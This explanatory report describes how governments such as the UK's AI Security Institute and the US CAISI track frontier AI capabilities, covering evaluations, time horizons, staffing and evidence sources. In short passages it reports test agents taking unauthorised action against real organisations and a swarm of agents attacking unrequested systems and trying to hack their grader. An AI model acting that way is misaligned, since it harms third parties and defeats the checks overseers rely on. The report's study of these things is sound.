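# How governments track the progress of frontier AI and use it to plan for what is coming

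## What strategic awareness of AI is and why governments want it

Strategic awareness of AI is a government's working knowledge of what AI can do now, what it may be able to do later, and what that means for the government's plans. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI systems, has a strategic awareness team. A centre in the US Department of Commerce does much the same work under other names.

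Governments want this knowledge because AI abilities are changing faster than governments usually act. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete by themselves had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then beat that pace, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. For a broader set of mostly software tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase in a year (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A budget or a law commonly takes a year or more to go from proposal to effect, and even voluntary guidance is slow. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking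 comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, according to its news listings.

Whether a protective measure is ready in time depends on warning time and lead time. Warning time is the time between learning that a capability is coming and its becoming available to people who could do harm with it. Lead time is how long the measure takes to go from decision to working order. If securing a country's hospital networks takes eighteen months and the warning comes six months ahead, the protection arrives a year late, however accurate the warning was. Better knowledge of AI can lengthen the warning time but not shorten the lead time, which is why the AI Security Institute (AISI) ties the work to preparedness, meaning measures taken before a harm or shock to make it less likely or less damaging. AISI's 2026 job advert *Product Lead, Strategic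 Awareness* gives the team's mission as using technical findings about the path of AI to help government prepare for "transformative AI", roughly AI powerful enough to reshape economies and societies.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear. When the British government founded AISI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that the term was contested. It also extended the institute's scope beyond frontier models to systems built for a single task if they could do serious harm. Models that design proteins plausibly qualify, and AISI now studies them.

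An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Typically, testers connect the model to software that lets it run commands and use tools, give it a task with clear success criteria, and score repeated attempts. One AISI evaluation simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In results from May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the US company Anthropic, completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The network was small and had no defenders, and the model started with access to it, so the result is better evidence of skill at sustained attacks than of likely success against a real company. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into tools, prompting and computing to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation lowers the score, which can make a model seem less capable than it is.

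Many of the leading companies keep their models closed, running them on servers they control, so they can refuse a customer, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, so nobody can withdraw access later. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute compared the two kinds on cyber tasks. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Planners can use the gap as a rough guide to how much warning they will have. Once a closed model shows a dangerous cyber skill, a comparable skill may be free to download within about half a year. This estimate covers only cyber skills,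 and the gap could be quite different in other fields, such as biology.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose a hotel hires a freelance programmer who has never seen its website to find out why the booking form rejects certain dates, and the job takes two hours. A model with a two-hour time horizon should complete software jobs of about that difficulty half the time. The hotel's regular programmer might need twenty minutes, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the human standard to a new hire or contractor with little background on the project, so the freelancer's time is the right comparison.

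The two hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. The model itself is typically several times faster. It succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the kind of task tested. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different in length.

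The required success rate matters as much as the length of the task. AISI prefers 80% for its cyber tests. By that standard, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, could complete tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, with a fixed limit on how much text the model could process. Comparing this figure with METR's two hours doesn't show that one model is eight times better than the other.

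Doubling time is how long a measure such as the time horizon takes to double. If the horizon today is H and the doubling time is d months, then after t months of steady growth the horizon is H × 2^(t/d). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, found a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon grows to a little over three hours in a year. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows to about ten hours. A revision to d that looks modest therefore greatly changes the capability trajectory, which is the past and projected path of what AI systems can do.

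### How the testing institutes began

The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. In November it made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. In the institute's founding paper, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, compared the release of ChatGPT to the launch of Sputnik and gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The institute later restated its aim as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of advanced AI".

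The paper gave two reasons why a state should do its own testing. Most evaluations of frontier systems took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only governments hold. Both reasons still apply, though the first has weakened a little as outside testers such as METR have grown.

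The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The US and UK institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year they had published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In 2025 both governments turned the work towards national security. On 14 February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, closer ties with defence and intelligence bodies, and an end to any focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among its priorities for evaluation. Strategic awareness still covers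 more than the new name suggests, however, as the 2026 advert calls for knowledge of labour markets, geopolitics and the loss of human control over AI.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the commercial potential of AI, though testing for safety and vulnerabilities would continue. The centre has since changed its name again, but CAISI remains the convenient short name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a remit centred on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

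### What strategic awareness is not

AISI and CAISI are not regulators, though people often think they are because they deal daily with AI companies. AISI cannot set rules or penalise companies for breaking them, and its founding paper ruled out both regulating and determining what regulation should be. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models, while AISI says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. These accounts differ at least in emphasis, but in both, the access depends on the companies' consent.

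People still disagree about whether governments should keep strategic awareness separate from regulation. A company may be more candid with testers who cannot fine it. But testers without legal powers see only what companies agree to show, and a company with something to hide has an incentive to show less. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

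Testing a model before release is different from approving it. AISI's evaluations have no pass mark, and its founding paper stated that the institute would neither declare any system safe nor take responsibility for release decisions. The American arrangement is voluntary too. In 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). A minister who hears that "the institute has tested it" still has to ask what the evidence was.

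Strategic awareness is harder to separate from espionage. Intelligence agencies try to learn what foreign programmes conceal, while strategic awareness relies mostly on models that testers can lawfully run, published research and information that companies volunteer. But the two cover some of the same subjects. CAISI, which works with the US intelligence community, has a remit that includes the capabilities of "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. It can learn much of this openly, because Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, which CAISI can download and test, as it did with GLM-5.2. A government still needs spies to learn about models that foreign developers have built but not released.

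### The decisions it serves

In cyber defence, the AI Security Institute (AISI) passes its findings to bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on how and how soon to strengthen their systems. In biosecurity, officials must judge whether restricting access to biological AI tools is worthwhile, and in October 2026 AISI published tests of whether AI coding agents could rebuild such tools from a scientific paper. For emergency planning, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director, reports that the institute ran exercises with national security partners so that teams could coordinate faster in a crisis. Legislators need to anticipate what AI will be able to do when a law takes effect, and *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports planned changes to British law and new arrangements for responding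 to incidents. In diplomacy, shared measurements give allies a common starting point, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June 2026 on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. Governments must also decide which protections need money now because they take longest to build, and which research might make later protection cheaper.

### The working cycle

The work that supports these decisions is a cycle of seven stages. Job descriptions on both sides of the Atlantic cover most of them, though one small team may handle several.

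| Stage | What it hands on | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Test results with their conditions; facts about new models and their use | Analysts who measure trends |
| Measure trends | A rate of change and its margin of error | Forecasters |
| Project | A range of dates or scenarios for a capability | Specialists in the field at risk, such as cyber defence or biology |
| Assess the risk | A judgement of who could do what harm, how soon, and against which defences | Authors of briefings |
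| Brief | A short paper or talk in plain language | Ministers and senior officials |
| Decide | An instruction, a budget or a date for another look | Departments and agencies that carry it out |
| Review | Missed forecasts, failed measures, unanswered questions | The people who gather evidence |

AISI's cyber work shows why the middle stages need separating. Its testers ran models on their tasks and fitted a curve to the results of the best model at each date. They cautioned that the curve was not a prediction, and that the evidence did not establish how the pace would evolve, when AI would reach a particular threshold, or how the skills would carry over to defended, real-world systems. An official who receives only the curve has to guess at all three. Projection addresses the first two questions, while risk assessment addresses the third and takes people who know how hospitals and banks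 run their networks.

Briefings on AI reach the top of government. An earlier AI Safety Institute job advert, *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, described work with ministers and senior officials across departments. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's office published a letter to the Prime Minister from the AI Security Institute (2026). CAISI's Frontier Assessment team writes reports, briefings and memos for US officials, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*.

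Officials have options between acting in full and waiting. They can take a low-regret measure, a step worth taking under nearly every plausible future, such as keeping offline copies of essential records. They can also set a trigger, an observable result that they agree in advance will lead to a specific decision or review. For example, a government might decide to review its protection of water companies as soon as any open-weight model completes a certain simulated attack. Officials then don't have to argue about what the result means in the week it arrives.

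Review then feeds the results into the next round of work. In its advert, AISI asks the team to interview the officials who read its products and to improve the products in response. The forecasts also need to be reviewed and updated often. In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months. Three months later it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 new models had outpaced that estimate too. A department that based a plan on the November estimate and reviewed its plans once a year would have used an outdated figure for about nine months.

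## Deciding where the team sits, what it covers and whom it hires

A government has three main options for where to put the team: a research body in a science or technology ministry, a unit in the intelligence services, or a unit beside the head of government. Britain has tried the first and third. AISI developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided DSIT's functions among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Months later, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT.

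### Three places for the team

A science ministry is the easiest place to do research. Staff can publish their methods, which attracts researchers and lets outsiders find mistakes, and the ministry can hire people who could not pass the vetting for intelligence work or would not want to. Companies may also prefer to give an unreleased model to a research body rather than a spy agency, particularly a foreign one. The main drawbacks are that the team has to get any secret information about weapons or foreign programmes from other agencies, and that its findings reach the head of government through a minister with other priorities. The team works at some distance from daily politics, but its independence is limited because the ministry usually wants AI companies to invest in the country. CAISI has the same problem in the US Department of Commerce.

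A government could instead put the team in an intelligence service, where staff already hold clearances, can combine test results with secret reports, and have established ways of sending assessments to ministers. Where a country keeps intelligence assessment apart from policymaking, analysts also have some protection when their findings are unwelcome. But the service recruits mostly from its own country's citizens, and its researchers can publish little, so outside scientists cannot check their work. Some of these limits are avoidable. For example, the National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice although it is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. A company might also hesitate to give its most valuable model to an agency whose other work includes hacking.

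A unit close to the head of government has the most influence. It can get answers from departments that would ignore a research institute, and a call from the leader's office may help persuade a reluctant company to cooperate. The prestige may also attract staff. But such a unit is also the most exposed to politics. New leaders reorganise their offices, and urgent requests crowd out slow research. Secret material is easier to handle there than in a science ministry, but leaks do more political damage, which may discourage staff from writing frankly.

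In Britain the move also brought AISI closer to people who benefit from good news about AI. It now sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI Taskforce. The Taskforce is responsible for carrying out the government's AI strategy, promoting growth and spreading AI through public services, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). If AISI found that a popular model was easy to manipulate, the finding would embarrass any colleagues introducing that model in tax offices.

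The Taskforce also has several reporting lines. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) identified Ollie Ilott as the senior official in charge. The government's announcement did not specify where AISI fits in this chain. Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) reported that experts disagreed about the wider reorganisation, which scattered technology policy across government.

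AISI's influence comes only partly from its place in the organisation chart, though. While it was still in DSIT, it told applicants that it had "direct lines to No. 10". Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. A link through one trusted person works quickly, but it can end abruptly if that person leaves. Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). When the government announced this, it had not yet named a new adviser to the Prime Minister.

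None of the three placements guarantees access to models either. AISI cannot compel companies to share them. In September 2026, two months after the move, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the reason as "Because they're American companies". Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). If an open-weight model matches a closed one four to seven months after its release, a 17-day delay uses up roughly a tenth of that time.

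For most governments, a research body outside the intelligence services looks like the best place for the team. Good technical staff are the hardest thing to get, so the placement should suit them. Without moving the whole team, the government can then add a small group cleared to read secret reports and give the body's director a fixed right to brief the head of government, perhaps every quarter.

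### How AISI divides the work

AISI's job adverts give the clearest public picture of how it organises strategic awareness. *Technical Engagement Lead*, an advert online by April 2025, described a Strategic Awareness team in which some staff wrote scenarios of how AI might develop and tracked events at the frontier, while others turned the results into presentations, demonstrations and reports for senior decision makers. Because both groups are in one team, the people who brief ministers can ask the researchers what a result shows, and the researchers hear which questions ministers are asking.

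By spring 2026 the team had split the communication work further. A product lead wrote rapid briefs, such as one on what a new model meant for different policy areas, while colleagues handled spoken briefings. The AI Security Institute gave applicants for the product lead post a task close to a normal day's work, asking them to write up a technical development from the previous week for a senior policymaker and then answer questions on it.

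For the research side, AISI's *Research Scientist* describes a "T-shaped" candidate with broad knowledge of frontier AI and deep expertise in one subject or method. The subjects include how companies train models, the supply of computing power, effects on jobs, and AI development outside the West. The methods include forecasting, statistical modelling and national security indicators. The work includes reading the literature, interviewing experts and running surveys. A small team cannot hire a specialist in everything, so it needs people who can cover for one another.

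AISI also built a second group, called Insights. AISI was advertising for its head by May 2026, at Grade 6, the rank just below the senior civil service. The post covers three teams:

- Situational Awareness reports quickly on new developments in AI, including progress towards AI that automates AI research.
- Risk Analysis owns an AI risk matrix, which AISI wants departments across government to use when they make policy.
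- Assessment is building "all-source" analysis, which combines secret intelligence with open information, and works with the government's existing threat analysts.

Strategic Awareness and Insights were probably separate groups working side by side, with Strategic Awareness doing the technical research and Insights combining it with intelligence for security officials and policymakers. The adverts for one do not mention the other, but they show that AISI placed the Strategic Awareness researchers in its research unit and asked the head of Insights to work with that unit on an agreed institutional view of where AI is heading. AISI also paid Strategic Awareness staff on a special technical scale, while the Insights post was on an ordinary civil service grade. The groups' work overlapped, since both wrote fast reports on new developments. AISI may have wanted separate reports for different readers,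 or Insights may have been taking over the fast reports.

AISI's *Strategy Lead* describes a third group, a nine-person Strategy team that sets the institute's direction, advises ministers directly on AI security and deals with legal obstacles to research, such as the law on computer misuse. The team is also responsible for winning the political support that AISI needs to operate. That is awkward for an adviser, because alarming advice may help an institute keep its budget. The team describes itself as a source of "friendly scrutiny" inside AISI, but a minister should still have someone outside the institute who can challenge its advice.

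Together these adverts range from jobs and supply chains to the loss of human control over AI. A new team of five or ten people should start with fewer subjects. It could cover a subject only if some department has to make a decision about it in the next year or two, and add subjects as new decisions come up. A team should also exempt some researchers from daily reporting, because new models come out so often that a group responsible for both will tend to put off the research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff by becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services.

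### Pay, clearance and other staffing problems

The adverts show what AISI offered for different kinds of skill. SC (security check) is the usual clearance for regular access to secret material, and DV (developed vetting) is a more intrusive check for regular access to top secret material.

| Post | Group | Pay | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scientist | Strategic Awareness | £65,000–£145,000, depending on level | SC, and willing to undergo DV |
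| Technical Engagement Lead | Strategic Awareness | £65,000–£145,000, depending on level | Able to meet DV criteria |
| Product Lead | Strategic Awareness | £85,000–£95,000 | SC |
| Head of Insights | Insights | £71,525–£79,440 | DV already held |
| Strategy Lead | Strategy | £54,415–£64,995 | SC |

The high figures depend on a "technical talent allowance" on top of the base salary. At the top level, AISI paid a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, which more than doubled the salary. AISI still pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government, so pay is not the only thing that attracts them. Early access to models and a chance to influence policy probably help.

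Because of the allowance, AISI's product lead, who writes briefs, started at £85,000, while the head of Insights, who leads three teams, started at £71,525. AISI was paying more for knowledge of AI than for experience in judging threats, although good advice needs both. A government that copies the allowance should consider extending it to the few assessment posts that are just as hard to fill.

Clearance, residency and visa rules further reduce the number of people a team can hire. AISI required the head of Insights to hold DV already, which excluded almost everyone who had not worked in or near national security, including most AI researchers. It accepted people without DV for the Technical Engagement Lead post, but warned that the criteria largely restricted the post to UK nationals. The Research Scientist post required at least two years of UK residency, and DSIT would not sponsor visas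 for the Product Lead, Strategy Lead and Insights posts. These rules exclude many foreign researchers. Vetting can also take months, and candidates may accept other jobs while they wait. The simplest remedy is to require the highest clearance only for people who will handle the most secret material, and to let the others start on unclassified work.

Turnover at the AI Security Institute (AISI) extends to its leaders. Adam Beaumont was its director in December 2025. When AISI wrote to the Prime Minister eleven months later, its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Leung had stepped back from her full-time post two months before the letter. Some turnover is deliberate, because AISI takes civil servants on loan from other departments and they later return. Loans spread knowledge of AI around government, but when people leave, the team can lose the reasons behind a forecast. A team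 should write down its assumptions when it makes a forecast, so that a successor can tell which assumption was wrong if the forecast fails.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, or may want to. AISI hired leaders from Google DeepMind in its first months and now has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A recent dispute outside AISI involved Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, who took a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in Parliament, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the AI minister whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by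 keeping the person out of particular decisions.

An analyst on a strategic awareness team can recuse themselves from tests of a former employer's model, but they can't avoid that employer in a forecast of the whole frontier, which covers every leading company. Managers can at least require staff to declare shares and job offers, ask a second analyst to check conclusions about a former employer, and set a waiting period before staff who have seen confidential results join a rival company. Long waiting periods would make recruitment even harder.

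### How other states arrange it

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies similar to AISI. Most governments placed theirs in or near a science, industry or digital ministry, but they differ in whether the body tests models itself.

South Korea opened its institute in 2024 inside a large state electronics laboratory, and Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute, so both began with technical staff who could run tests. Japan put its institute in a government agency for information technology, with several ministries taking part. Much of its early work was guidance on how others should test, and it also works with AISI on the science of evaluation under the *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*. Canada's institute sits in the industry ministry and relies on outside research bodies for much of its science.

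India and China lean further towards coordination. India announced a "hub and spoke" design in 2025, in which a central office directs projects at universities and other institutions. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies. It represents its members abroad, and they do the technical work. Australia was still setting up its institute in May 2026, according to the Australian Government (2026). Most of these arrangements date from when the bodies were founded, and some may have changed. An official who plans to rely on one of these bodies should ask whether its own staff run tests, because a body called an institute may not.

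### What a state without its own laboratory can do

Running a laboratory is expensive and risky. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later made changes to secure its test systems. A small state can reasonably leave the most dangerous tests to others, as long as it employs people who can judge the results.

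A few engineers can run simpler tests with free tools. AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in 2024, and in June 2026 it began sharing more of the engineering behind its tests. With Inspect and rented computers, the engineers can test any open-weight model without asking its developer. They can also test many closed models after release by paying for access. They still cannot see models before release, when a warning is most useful.

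Joint testing lets governments share the work. In July 2025 AISI reported on an international exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. AISI and CAISI have also jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A state with few engineers can still contribute material the larger institutes lack, such as test questions in its own language or examples of local fraud. Test questions in other languages matter because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language with less training data.

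Much of this cooperation goes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public testing bodies that met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation. DSIT (2026) described the network and bilateral agreements as among AISI's main ways of sharing methods. Britain has been actively pursuing such agreements. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, talked of working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She said that AISI's tests of Claude Mythos had attracted interest from many other countries.

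The joint statement that Britain and Germany issued in June 2026 covers research, testing and international standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. In the text published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the two governments also say they want their work to draw on and contribute to that of other public institutions. Britain's renewed partnership with Canada, announced in October, is more practical. The two countries' institutes will share information on frontier capabilities and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Staff exchanges may be the most useful part for a country with little testing experience, because people who run evaluations learn how easily a score can mislead.

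In November 2026 Britain also offered to open AISI to other countries. A government considering the offer should first ask what the AI companies have agreed to, because a company that lets AISI test an unreleased model may not have agreed to let another government see the results. The government should also ask what happens if Britain's own access stops, as it did for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

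A country that joins another country's institute still needs staff at home. Suppose a country of five million people can afford four. One could follow new models and read test reports from abroad, and another could test open-weight models in the national language. A third could work with hospitals, banks and power companies to find out how exposed they are to the AI capabilities described in those reports, and the fourth could brief ministers. The third job is the hardest for an ally to do, since AISI does not know which of the country's hospitals still run outdated software.

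## Getting the evidence

Evidence about frontier AI comes from seven kinds of source. AI companies control most of those that would be most useful to governments, and the easiest evidence to get is usually the oldest.

| Source | What it shows | How late it arrives | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | What anyone can do with AI today | Days or weeks after release | The developer, or nobody once the weights are public |
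| Pre-release access | What customers will soon have | Often only days or weeks before release | The developer |
| Internal results and research logs | What exists now, and how fast research is moving | At once for staff, months later for outsiders | The developer |
| Computing and investment data | What developers will be able to build | Plans appear a year or more ahead, accounts a few months behind | Chip makers, cloud companies, investors and developers |
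| Incident and near-miss reports | What models do when safeguards fail | Days to many months, or never | The developer or the victim |
| Usage data | Who uses AI, and for what | At once for the developer, months later for official surveys | Developers and statistics offices |
| Foreign intelligence | What other countries' developers conceal | Unpredictable | Intelligence agencies |

### What each source can show

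Testing public models is the cheapest way to start, and outsiders can check the results by repeating the tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used public data to show that progress on several measures of capability sped up around 2024, when developers released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to work whose correctness is harder to check. Few benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) can compare old and new models, and those that can are weighted towards programming and mathematics.

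With pre-release access, testers can warn the people who run vulnerable systems before a model is released. But they have little time to elicit the model's full abilities, and the developer decides which version they see. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for an access period. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, according to *Updates*, its list of work. In January 2025, METR argued that such testing is not enough because a model can be dangerous before its release, for example if thieves steal it or the developer's own staff use it.

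Internal results and research logs show what a company has built and how quickly its research is going, but single figures from them are hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line of code was as useful and concise as before. Under that assumption, every economic model Kwa tried implied that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some colleagues at METR disagreed, and the assumption is questionable because AI can write long-winded code. Anthropic can check how much of the code its researchers needed, but outsiders cannot.

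Computing and investment data give the earliest warning, since developers must order chips and arrange electricity long before they train a model. The data show what a company can afford to attempt but not whether it will succeed. Revenue growth can mislead when companies are grouped together. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share would have sped up combined growth even if neither company had grown faster than before.

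Incident reports can reveal behaviour that testers did not think to look for. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the software that was grading them, as Anthropic's chief executive described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). But developers may take a long time to notice a failure. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that filters dangerous requests as part of its chemical and biological safeguards. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. A government that waits for companies to report incidents will therefore miss those the companies have not found.

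Usage data show whether people are using a capability outside the laboratory. A developer can see within hours that customers have started using a model to search for software flaws, while an official survey might cover AI in general and be published months later. Developers also choose what to publish. Their misuse reports, for instance, cover only misuse that they detected and decided to disclose.

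A team tracking foreign developers can combine intelligence with open information such as published weights, job adverts and chip imports. Intelligence agencies may learn of a hidden model early, but secrecy limits who can check the report or act on it. Without such a report, analysts should assume that a Chinese company's best internal model is ahead of its latest public one, as it often is at American companies.

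### How far released models lag behind

A government that tests only released models lags behind what companies already have, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them and never release some models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described extensive internal use of its most capable models, with Claude writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the AI agents that developers use internally.

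Estimates of the lag must rely on a few cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It announced its o3 model, with test scores, in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, in April 2025. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and offered it to a limited group of organisations. These cases measure the lag from different starting points, and they leave out models that companies never released. A planner could reasonably assume a lag of six weeks to seven months, and longer for some models.

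The lag matters more when progress is fast. If internal models follow METR's latest trend, in which time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best internal model would have a time horizon 1.3 to 4 times as long as the best public one. A government that learned of a cyber skill when a company's staff first used it could have about five to fourteen months' warning before anyone could download a comparable model. That includes the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up.

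### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the fullest public example of what an outside evaluator can learn from a company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

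Anthropic gave METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented". METR also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, while METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

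METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic also gave METR the date when most employees could first use each model, so METR could put models that were never released on the same timeline as the others. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

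The change in pace became much clearer when METR's chart included unreleased internal models. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models' results did not fit that explanation. A government with only public data would have had good reason to tell ministers that the trend was unchanged.

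The estimate is still uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would barely count as an acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look larger. When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

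METR therefore considered non-public evidence as well as the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade, so the finding may not hold for more open-ended work.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which they estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them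 about twelve times faster at their own work.

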